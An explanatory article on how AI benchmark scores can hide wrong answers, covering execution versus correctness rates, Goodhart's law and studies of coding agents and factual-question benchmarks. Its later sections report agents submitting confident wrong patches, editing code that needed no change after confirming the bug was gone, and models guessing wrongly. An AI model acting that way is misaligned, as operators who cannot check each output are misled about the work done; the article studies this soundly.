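# When high benchmark scores hide wrong answers: execution success, correctness and how to report them

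## Benchmark scores, pipeline stages and Goodhart's law

AI benchmarks are standard tests in which researchers give a system a fixed set of tasks, score its output and publish the result, usually as one percentage. Many of these tasks have several steps, and a system can complete the early ones and still give a wrong answer. For example, a language model might have to write a program that calculates the average of 4, 6 and 11. If the program adds the three numbers and divides by 2, it will run without an error message and print 10.5, although the correct answer is 7.

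### Stages, graders and scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, which is the ability people want to know about. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether an answer exactly matches the reference answer.

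In GSM8K only the final answer counts. Other benchmarks test a pipeline, a chain of steps that each work on the previous step's output. A stage is any step that someone can check separately. The averaging task has three stages: the model must submit a program, the program must run, and the number must be right. Execution success means that the output compiles, runs or finishes without an error, whatever its content. Correctness means that the output does what the task asked, and the check for it must not depend on whether the program ran. The program that printed 10.5 had execution success without correctness. This is a silent failure, a wrong output that passes an early check and raises no error.

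The grader determines whether an output passes. It can be a test suite, a reference answer, a human or another language model. Execution success is easy to grade because software can detect a crash automatically. Correctness takes more work to grade because someone has to know the right answer beforehand, write tests that only right answers pass, or read the output. That difference in effort is one reason to expect benchmark designers to rely on the early stages.

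The headline score is the single percentage people usually quote for a result. Suppose a model gets 100 tasks like the averaging one, 90 of its programs run, and 60 print the right number. Its headline score could accurately be given as 90% (the share of programs that ran), 60% (a joint rate, out of all assigned tasks), or 67% (a conditional rate, out of the programs that ran). A benchmark may also have a gate, a rule that gives no credit for later stages when an earlier one fails. With a gate, the ten programs that crashed earn nothing for any parts of the calculation they got right.

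### Competence and construct validity

A benchmark score measures how a system did on particular tasks with a particular grader. Competence is the ability to do that kind of work in general, including tasks outside the benchmark. A score can overstate or understate competence, and SWE-bench Verified has examples of both. This benchmark, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A system reads a description of what is wrong and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests.

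OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. A system that solves the problem correctly but gives the function another name fails. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible to solve. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it already had information about roughly which release of the software introduced the parameter.

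Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply it to AI. They argue that something as abstract as reasoning has no definite measure, as length does with a ruler, so somebody has to show that a benchmark is a good proxy for it. Validity therefore depends on the claim as much as on the test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning. Similarly, the imaginary model's 90% is a sound figure for how often its programs run, but not for how often it can work out an average.

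Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how much attention designers pay to this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed these down with keywords and a screening model, and had 29 experts read the rest. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. About six in ten papers therefore had either no definition or a disputed one. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, though even a suggestion by the authors that their design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

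The finding most relevant to pipelines is that 61.2% of the benchmarks treated their phenomenon as a composite. "Agentic capabilities" might include recognising what the user wants and producing output in the right structure. Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure such components separately. Where a benchmark requires a strict output format, as 21.1% did, they recommend a separate test of formatting so that formatting errors aren't mistaken for bad reasoning. They accept that a combined measure can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

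These percentages are approximate, despite the decimals. Most papers had only one reviewer, and on the 46 reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only conference papers, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues studied what designers wrote about their benchmarks, whereas Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that benchmarks for the same ability should rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the rankings often agreed as closely across abilities as within one. Some of this agreement may arise because a model that is good at one ability really is good at the others. That explanation is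 less convincing for BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias. When Desai and colleagues scored it by accuracy, its rankings matched those of the reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far has not considered what happens when developers try to raise a score. The classic account of this problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation through the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals would account for some of that, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference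 in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law is similar. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

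None of these formulations gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. A benchmark score is a proxy for the goal of competence. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates all four variants with basketball examples, three of which use height as a proxy for skill.

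*Regressional* Goodhart is a matter of noise. A score M is the true ability G plus some error ε:

M = G + ε

Choosing the system with the highest M selects partly for ability and partly for luck, so the winner's ability will on average be lower than its score. If ability and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, then a system with score m has an expected ability of μ + r(m − μ), where μ is the average ability and r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability. If r is 0.5, a system that scores ten points above average is probably about five points better than average. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is unlikely to be as good as the best player, who may be much shorter. If twenty versions of a model each have a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best of the twenty will score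 about 78 by luck alone. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible here, but its score is likely to be too high, and testing it on new questions will correct that.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. SWE-bench Verified has such a range near the top. OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that scores above roughly 84% must have passed some faulty ones, and passing those is weak evidence of good engineering.

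*Causal* Goodhart comes from raising the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and start practising basketball, but this would improve only their skill (the proxy), not their height (the goal). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that applies to any benchmark with a learned grader. If informative answers tend to be long, the grader may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

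*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as an aspiring professional who lies about his height. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that in 2025 the company's Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

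### Poor measures and spoiled measures

People now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any misleading number, which conflates two faults that need different repairs. Some measures are poor from the start. Execution success is a poor measure of correctness in this sense, because a program can run and be wrong even when no one has tuned a model on anything, as the averaging program did when it printed 10.5. Other measures are good enough at first and become poor because developers select or tune systems on them. Only these are cases of Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because Goodhart was describing an observed regularity that then collapsed, and a measure that was poor from the start has little regularity to lose. The sections below treat the two faults separately.

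SWE-bench Verified was a somewhat poor measure from the beginning because some of its tests were faulty, even though three experts had checked each of the 1,699 candidate problems to weed out such faults. It was still useful, and OpenAI says it gave a strong signal of progress at first. Then the problems and their solutions got into training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem statement. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the score.

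A measure can be spoiled in this way without cheating. Bean and colleagues think test items are likely to leak into training data even when developers act in good faith. They add that heavy use of a benchmark has a similar effect, because researchers keep the techniques that happen to suit it. A spoiled measure also does not mean that the systems have got worse. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may then correlate less than before, which makes one score a worse predictor of the other, but the pupils need not be worse off.

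The regressional variant is hard to place in this scheme because the noise was in the score from the start. The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the variant does not feel like something the original law was about, and that any natural definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection has some merit, but the winning version's score overestimates its quality by more as a developer tries more versions, and this overestimate does not arise without selection. The variant therefore fits better with the effects of pressure than with measures that were poor from the start.

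A poor measure needs a better check. Grading for correctness would have caught the averaging program, regardless of how the model was trained. A spoiled measure needs tasks that developers have not selected or tuned on. Showing that a measure was spoiled requires evidence that the score tracked the ability better before there was pressure to raise it than afterward. A single low rate of correctness among programs that run cannot show this.

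Both faults matter for safety because laboratories use capability scores in deployment decisions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* links these scores to decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. It also estimates that about 30% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests fail correct work, which lowers scores and can hide a dangerous ability. Others pass incomplete work, which raises scores and can lead people to rely on a system for work it gets wrong.

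## How stage success rates combine into one score

### The chain formula

Suppose a benchmark assigns N tasks like the averaging one. N₁ of them get a submission, N₂ get a submission that runs, and N₃ get one that runs and gives the right result. The joint rate for all three stages is N₃/N. Multiplying and dividing by the counts in between turns it into a product of conditional rates:

N₃/N = (N₁/N) × (N₂/N₁) × (N₃/N₂)

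In terms of probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that", this is the chain formula:

P(correct) = P(submitted) × P(runs | submitted) × P(correct | runs)

If a system submits programs for 90 of 100 tasks, and 72 of those programs run and 54 give the right result, the three stage rates are 90%, 80% and 75%. Their product is 54%, although none of the three rates looks bad on its own.

The formula works even when the stages are not independent. Hard tasks may cause both crashes and wrong results, but the rates already reflect this because each one counts only the tasks that passed every earlier stage. If no task passes some stage, the formula cannot be used because the next rate would require dividing by zero, and the joint rate is zero.

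*I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for simulated robots that must leave a building, follow an outdoor route, enter another building and find an object inside. The best agent left the first building on 45.40% of missions. Among missions that had passed every earlier stage, it completed the outdoor route on 79.75%, entered the second building on 52.38% and found the object on 21.21%. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of 4.02%. These percentages correspond to 174 missions, of which 79, 63, 33 and 7 were still successful after each successive stage.

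The conditional rates have to come from the same runs. Shu and colleagues also tested each stage separately from a fresh starting position, and the agent's success rates were 45.5%, 76%, 51% and 40.5%. Multiplying these gives 7.1%, well above the agent's 4.02% on full missions. The whole difference comes from the search for the object, where the agent succeeded 40.5% of the time from a fresh start but only 21.2% at the end of a mission. One likely reason is that a robot can complete one stage and still be badly placed for the next. The size of the drop is uncertain because only 33 missions reached the last stage.

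### Early stages as upper bounds

A conditional rate can't exceed 100%, so the joint rate can only fall or stay level from one stage to the next:

P(correct) ≤ P(runs) ≤ P(submitted)

An execution rate of 95% therefore means that at most 95% of the results are right. It sets no minimum, since every program that ran could have given a wrong result. The upper limit depends on crashed programs giving no result, which is true of the averaging task but not of every pipeline.

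The gap between correctness and its upper bound, the execution rate, varies between benchmarks and is sometimes small. *DecompGym* (2026) tests whether language models can design algorithms that break a large optimisation problem into smaller ones. Of 972 first attempts, 962 ran, 876 also passed a check of the solution and the method, and 853 also met a target for solution quality. The execution rate was therefore 99%, and 88% of attempts met all the criteria. The gap is smaller in *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026), where a model chooses steps from a fixed list and ordinary software assembles them into a program. On 300 data-processing tasks, the software rejected 9 plans before running them, 13 programs ran without error but failed the final checks, and 278 passed. Reading the execution rate of 97% as the success rate would overstate success by about four percentage points.

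A bound stops being informative when it reaches 100%. When the models in *DecompGym* could reflect on a failed attempt and try again, all 972 cases ran by the second attempt. The number that met the quality target rose from 947 at that point to 970 after ten attempts, while the execution rate stayed at 100%.

### Three systems and three rankings

The following numbers are invented. Three systems each get the same 100 tasks and submit a program for every one.

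| Invented system | Programs that ran | Right results | Execution rate | Joint rate | Conditional rate | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 45 | 98% | 45% | 46% | 53 |
| B | 70 | 52 | 70% | 52% | 74% | 18 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 20% | 18% | 90% | 2 |

System A ranks first by execution rate, B by joint rate and C by conditional rate. All three rankings are arithmetically correct, and real benchmarks produce similar reversals. If a results table includes the counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

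Which rate to use depends on its purpose. Someone who hands over 100 tasks and wants as many right results as possible should look at the joint rate and choose B. Someone deciding whether to trust the result of a program that ran needs the conditional rate. The execution rate is not enough for either purpose, although it may help a developer find out why programs crash.

Penalizing silent failures, which are wrong results with no error message, can also change which system scores best. System A produced 53 of them. If a right result gains one point and a silent failure loses one, A scores −8, B 34 and C 16. If a silent failure loses three points instead, B falls to −2 and C leads with 12. A system that rarely finishes can therefore be the best choice where errors are harmful and hard to notice.

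Multiplying the execution rate by the conditional rate gives the joint rate, which is 45% for System A and 52% for System B. Averaging the two rates instead gives 72.0 for A and 72.1 for B, which makes the systems look equal even though B got seven more results right and had 35 fewer silent failures. An average lets a high rate at one stage make up for a low rate at the other, but the task requires success at both. A system whose programs all ran but gave wrong results would average 50, and a system that ran only one program and got it right would average almost the same.

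The same relationship holds when a grader gives partial marks. *MechReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about physical mechanisms, defines one mean over all items, scoring any item without a valid answer as zero, and another over valid answers only. The first equals the second multiplied by the share of items with a valid answer. Infrastructure failures also score zero in the mean over all items, so problems unrelated to the model's reasoning can lower it.

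### Which tasks a conditional rate covers

System C's conditional rate of 90% comes from only 20 tasks, while A's 46% comes from 98. C's 20 tasks may have been the easiest, and A and B may each have got 19 of them right. C, with 18, would then be the weakest of the three on those tasks, despite having the highest conditional rate. This selection effect arises because the early stages determine which tasks each system's conditional rate covers, and those tasks differ between systems.

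Selection can also make an improved system look worse. Suppose C's developers fix most of its crashes, so that 60 programs run and 40 are right. The conditional rate falls from 90% to 67%, while the joint rate rises from 18% to 40%. The conditional rate falls because C's programs for harder tasks now run and some give wrong answers, not because C has become worse at anything.

A system can get a perfect conditional rate by answering almost nothing. *Selective Monocular Precession Estimation under Geometric and Evaluation Ambiguity* (2026), which studies how to estimate the wobble of a rotating object from single-camera views, allows a method to withhold its estimate when the images don't determine the answer. It notes that a method could have no observed errors among its estimates "by refusing nearly everything", so it sorts every planned scene into one of four groups, which must add up to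 the total: correct estimates, wrong estimates, valid decisions to withhold, and runs that did not finish. This separates justified refusals from crashes, which a plain execution rate would not do.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) give real examples of both problems in *AhaBench*. In one set of 50 tasks, they taught models a computation through a worked example, then asked for the answer to a new input. A model could run out of time without answering. When the lesson included an explanation and code, Kimi K2 Thinking was right every time it answered, but it answered only 18 of the 50 tasks, so its joint rate was 36%. Qwen 3.6 Plus was right on 95.9% of the tasks it answered and 94.0% of all 50. Anyone choosing by conditional rate would have picked Kimi, which solved fewer than half as many tasks as Qwen.

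Cheng and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 show the selection effect within a single model. With no lesson, the model answered 37 tasks and got 17 right (45.9%). They also calculated its no-lesson accuracy on only the 23 tasks it had answered under all three teaching conditions (no lesson, the answer alone, and the full lesson). It got 13 of those right (56.5%). Both calculations used the same answers, but accuracy was higher in the second because the narrower set left out 14 tasks, of which the model had got only 4 right.

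Restricting a comparison to tasks that every system completed, as Cheng and colleagues did for their teaching conditions, ensures that the systems are compared on the same tasks. But those tasks may be easier than the rest, as they were here, and the resulting rates don't describe the whole benchmark. A joint rate over all 50 tasks avoids this problem, but it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones, so readers also need the counts for each stage.

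Even nearly equal conditional rates can be hard to interpret. Shu and colleagues compared their robot agent with a simpler system that used the same navigation software in a fixed order, without checking whether each stage was complete. The agent reached the final search on 33 missions and found the object on 7 of them (21.2%). The simpler system reached the final search on only 10 missions and found the object on 2 (20.0%). The agent's additional missions may have been harder, in which case it was better at searching than the rates suggest, but there were too few successes to tell.

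### Separate averages and joint success

Benchmarks often report how a system did on each part of a task but not how often it got all the parts right. The separate averages are not enough to calculate this joint rate. Suppose a system writes a plan and a program for each of 100 tasks, and 80 of the plans and 70 of the programs are right. If the 20 wrong plans and 30 wrong programs are on different tasks, 50 tasks have both parts right. If every task with a wrong plan also has a wrong program, 70 tasks do. The joint rate can therefore be anything from 50% to 70%, and it is 56% if the two kinds of failure are independent. The average of the two scores, 75%, is higher than any possible joint rate.

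For two success rates p and q, the general rule is:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(p, q)

*IBBench-Light* (2026) uses this rule to test how models respond to directives in a text. It gives each model 144 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt asks the model to execute a directive and the other asks it to process the directive as text. A pair counts as correct only if both responses are right. A model with 95% accuracy at processing and 40% at executing must therefore have a joint rate between 35% and 40%. The 95% is still the relevant number for an application that only processes text.

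The range widens with more parts. With five parts that are each right 80% of the time, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. The parts must also be right in the same output. In the study of rotating objects, an estimate is correct only if its axis is within 10 degrees and its rate of precession within 15% of the true values, so a good axis from one estimate and a good rate from another don't count as a success.

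A benchmark of scientific software shows how far averages can be from joint success. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging-101*, tested seven models on 57 tasks in computational imaging, which means reconstructing an image from indirect measurements, as a CT scanner does. They ran three kinds of test:

- In the planning test, a model describes how it would prepare the data, model the physics and reconstruct the image. Two experts must agree that each part is right.
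- In the function test, a model writes the code for one part at a time, and automatic tests compare the output of each function with reference values.
- In the end-to-end test, a model writes and runs the whole program, and passes if the final image is close enough to a reference.

Claude-4.6-Opus planned the data preparation correctly on 39 of the 57 tasks, the physics on 45 and the reconstruction method on 52. Depending on how the errors overlapped, between 22 and 39 plans could have been fully correct, and 29 were. On the function test, 1,240 of its 1,437 functions passed, or 86%. But a task needs about 25 functions on average, and every function passed on only 13 tasks, or 23%. The 86% would be a reasonable headline score for writing individual functions, but very misleading as a score for writing the complete set a task needs.

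### When a failed stage does not end the task

Chen and colleagues also grouped Claude-4.6-Opus's end-to-end results by how it did on the other two tests. Each cell below gives the number of end-to-end successes out of the tasks in that group.

| | Plan right | Plan wrong | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions right | 5 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 13 |
| Some functions wrong | 8 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 11 of 44 |
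| All tasks | 13 of 29 | 4 of 28 | 17 of 57 |

The model did best on tasks where it had got both the plan and the functions right, succeeding on 5 of 7. Chen and colleagues attribute the two failures to integration, which required the model to keep data shapes and variable names consistent across several files. Neither of the other tests covers this. Where both the plan and the functions were wrong, the model still succeeded on 3 of 22 tasks. Of its 17 successes, 12 were on tasks where it had failed at least one of the other tests.

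The simple chain formula does not work here, because it assumes that a failure at one stage rules out success at the next. A pipeline that allows recovery needs a second term:

P(success) = P(success | plan right) × P(plan right) + P(success | plan wrong) × P(plan wrong)

For Claude-4.6-Opus this is (13/29 × 29/57) + (4/28 × 28/57), or 17/57. In the averaging task the second term is zero, because a program that crashes prints no number.

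For the same reason, a model can succeed end to end on more tasks than it passes in the earlier tests. Claude-4.6-Opus got all the functions right on 13 tasks but succeeded end to end on 17. For GLM-5, the figures were 1 and 7. Counting only the end-to-end successes where the plan and the functions were also right would have reduced Claude-4.6-Opus's score from 17 tasks to 5.

Some of these apparent recoveries may have occurred simply because the three tests were separate attempts. In the function test, Chen and colleagues gave the model the reference plan and correct versions of the other parts of the program. In the end-to-end test, the model made a new plan and wrote everything itself. A wrong plan in the planning test therefore doesn't prove that the end-to-end run followed a wrong plan. Testing the stages separately also helps explain why the plan and function results were almost unrelated.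 The plan was right on 7 of the 13 tasks where all the functions were right, and on 22 of the other 44.

The counts are also small. For 5 successes out of 7, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 92%, and for 3 out of 22 it runs from about 5% to 33%. The difference between those two groups is probably real, but smaller differences are unreliable. Chen and colleagues conclude that a right plan matters more than right functions, because the success rate differs by 31 percentage points between right and wrong plans and by 21 points between right and wrong functions. If one more task with right functions and a wrong plan had succeeded, the difference would have been 27 points for plans and 29 for functions, reversing the order.

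Chen and colleagues' descriptions of individual runs are nevertheless good evidence that real recovery happens. On a CT task, the model's code for the physics and the reconstruction had failed the function tests. In the end-to-end run, mismatched array shapes and large image errors revealed the problem, and the model had a working program by the fifth round. On another task, a video of a black hole, the model skipped the recommended step of modeling motion between frames. The motion in the test video happened to be slow and smooth, so the image was worse than the reference but still good enough to pass.

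The model recovered in the CT run because its errors were visible. A silent failure gives a model much less information for finding the error. On one MRI task, all seven models left out a step that corrects for uneven sensitivity in the scanner's coils. The code ran and its output had the right shape, but some regions of the image were too bright and others too dark. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude-4.6-Opus on this task 50 times, it made the same kind of mistake in 47 runs.

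## Submitting an answer compared with being right

The earliest check a benchmark can make is whether a system submitted anything. Software can do this without running the output, and any finished output passes. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured the gap between passing this check and being correct for coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands on their own.

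### Four coding agents on 50 tasks

Mehta took 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects. Four models each tried every task five times, for 250 runs per model. The *submit rate* is the share of runs in which the model submitted a non-empty patch (a set of changes to the code). The *resolve rate* is the share of runs in which the patch passed all the project's tests. Passing the tests is much better evidence of a correct fix than submitting a patch, though it doesn't guarantee one.

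An empty patch leaves the bug in place, so only a submitted patch can pass. The resolve rate is therefore the share of tasks where the model submitted a patch and the patch passed. Dividing it by the submit rate gives the share of submitted patches that passed, shown in the last column.

| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Resolved among submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
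| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% |

GPT-5 ranks first by submit rate, Claude by resolve rate and Gemini by conditional rate, much like the three invented systems in the previous section. Mehta emphasises that Gemini submitted least often but resolved more than GPT-5. That reversal could be partly luck, since the 95% confidence intervals for their resolve rates overlap (36–52% for GPT-5 and 42–56% for Gemini). Llama 4's submit rate was 29 points higher than Gemini's, but its resolve rate was 32 points lower. That difference in resolve rates is less likely to be luck, because Llama 4's interval (10–26%) is well below Gemini's.

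Newer models have overtaken all four. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, so the 44% is no guide to what OpenAI's models can do now. The gap between submit rates and resolve rates is the lasting finding. Three models with submit rates of 97% or more had resolve rates ranging from 18% to 65%.

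Mehta's criticism of submit rate is open to the objection that no serious leaderboard ranks agents by it. He accepts that rigorous leaderboards report the resolve rate, but replies that companies using agents rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix. Their operators watch whether the agent returned a patch and whether the run finished, which amounts to watching the submit rate. This is plausible, although Mehta offers no data on how common such monitoring is. He also criticises leaderboards for relying on a single attempt per task, which gives a noisy estimate. That criticism is fair but doesn't answer the objection, because testing a single attempt still checks correctness. More broadly, he replies that submit rate reveals an "action bias" in evaluation, which rewards agents for acting even when they are wrong.

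### The same mistake five times

Without tests, an operator might run an agent several times and trust it if the runs agree. Mehta's results show why this can fail. He uses *silent semantic failure* for a task on which a model submits a patch in all five runs and none of the five passes. This is narrower than a silent failure in general, which needs only one wrong output. He then calculates what share of a model's failed runs come from such tasks:

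silent semantic failure rate = (5 × number of such tasks) / (number of runs that did not pass)

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, which accounted for 95 of its 139 failed runs, or 68%. The share was 80% for Llama 4 (33 tasks), 40% for Claude (7 tasks) and 16% for Gemini (4 tasks).

The silent semantic failure rate is lower than the share of failures that a submission check would miss, although Mehta treats them as the same. A submission check would have missed all 139 of GPT-5's failures, because GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run. Claude's submit and resolve rates imply that about 79 of its 87 failed runs ended in a submission. That is 91%, more than twice its silent semantic failure rate. The rate is better understood as the share of failures that would get past both a submission check and a check for consistency across runs.

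Gemini's low rate also needs careful interpretation, because its failures to submit look more like a model getting stuck than a model recognising that it had no answer. Mehta describes its failures as honest because it often submitted nothing. But on one task in the plotting library matplotlib, Gemini repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit in all five runs. A simple detector of repeated commands caught every task on which Gemini never submitted, which makes these failures easy for an operator to spot.

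The wrong patches from five attempts at one task go wrong in similar ways, which suggests they don't come from random slips. Mehta attributes this to the model misreading the bug report the same way each time and then writing much the same code to match. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy converted a certain kind of array into another type without telling the user. The right fix was to remove the conversion by changing four lines. Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning about it. It spent 30 to 50 steps on this in each run, and all five patches failed. GPT-5 misread the report the same way but took about seven steps, and its five patches also failed.

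To test the explanation more widely, Mehta measured how much code the failed patches for each task shared. For GPT-5, the average overlap (code tokens found in both patches, divided by tokens found in either) was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for patches from different tasks. The other models' overlaps ranged from 0.38 to 0.67. Mehta calls the patches nearly identical, but these figures are too low to support that. Patches from different tasks are also a weak comparison, because patches for the same bug will share file and variable names even if they take different approaches. The overlaps are consistent with a repeated misreading, but the Astropy case is clearer evidence of one.

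Some bug reports seem to mislead several models. Eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run, and seven tasks produced silent semantic failures in at least three of the four models. Mehta thinks the obvious reading of these reports suggests the wrong fix, although faulty tests could explain some of the failures. Another 16 tasks produced silent failures in only one model, so task difficulty can't fully explain these failures.

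Telling models to think first made little difference to their resolve rates. When Mehta told them to state their understanding of the bug before editing, GPT-5's rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When he told GPT-5 to write a failing test before changing the code, its resolve rate was 44.0%, although its silent semantic failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. A model that has misread the bug report may well write a test for the wrong behaviour, in which case passing that test would only confirm the mistake.

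Mehta also looked for warning signs that don't require tests, and found that silent semantic failures were more common on tasks where a model took fewer steps. The correlation was weak (−0.26) and was calculated across all four models together. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and had 19 of these failures, while Gemini averaged 78.5 steps and had 4. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between models, which would make it less useful for spotting a particular model's bad runs.

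### Bugs that were already fixed

When the code needs no change, a higher submit rate means more mistakes. In a separate test of abstention, Mehta applied the official fix before the agent started and then gave the agent the original bug report. An agent that checked would have found nothing to repair. On ten tasks with five runs each, every model still submitted changes in 60–90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in 40% of runs.

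Ten tasks is a small sample, but Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found the same behaviour on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their five models made needless edits in 35–65% of cases. This range may be lower partly because they ignored changes to tests, comments and documentation, whereas Mehta counted any non-empty patch. The models and the software around them also differed.

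Someone who sends an agent a bug report usually wants a change, so some of these edits may come from following an implied instruction. Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments with wording support this. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone on 60.5% of tasks. This fell to 36.5% with an explicit instruction to edit the code, and to 47.5% with an instruction to reproduce the bug first. When the instruction also allowed the agent to abstain if there was nothing to fix, the figure rose to 88.5%. But implied instructions don't explain all of these edits, because some agents changed the code even after establishing that the bug was gone.

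Allowing agents to abstain had a drawback, which Gloaguen and colleagues tested with another 150 tasks. In these, an earlier, incorrect patch had left the bug unfixed, so the agent needed to act. The table shows how often each model edited the code.

| Model and instruction | Edited when the bug was fixed | Edited when the bug remained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 35% | 29% |
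| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told it may abstain | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told it may abstain | 12% | 6% |

Both models edited working code at least as often as broken code, whichever instruction they had. The comparison is rough because the tasks with a remaining bug were harder. Starting from the original code, Sonnet 4.6 solved only 27% of them, compared with 72% of the main set. Even so, the new instruction seems to have made the models edit less overall without making them better at judging when an edit was needed. This would have looked like a large improvement on a benchmark that included only fixed bugs.

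### Wrong guesses and declined answers

Factual questions raise the same issue in a simpler form, since a model can either answer or admit that it doesn't know. If a benchmark counts only right answers, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, and the version it released in October 2026 has 3,000, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

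A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining a question costs nothing. There is also a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

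In Artificial Analysis' autumn 2026 results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong and declined or only partly answered the rest. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can easily check each answer, but Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis.

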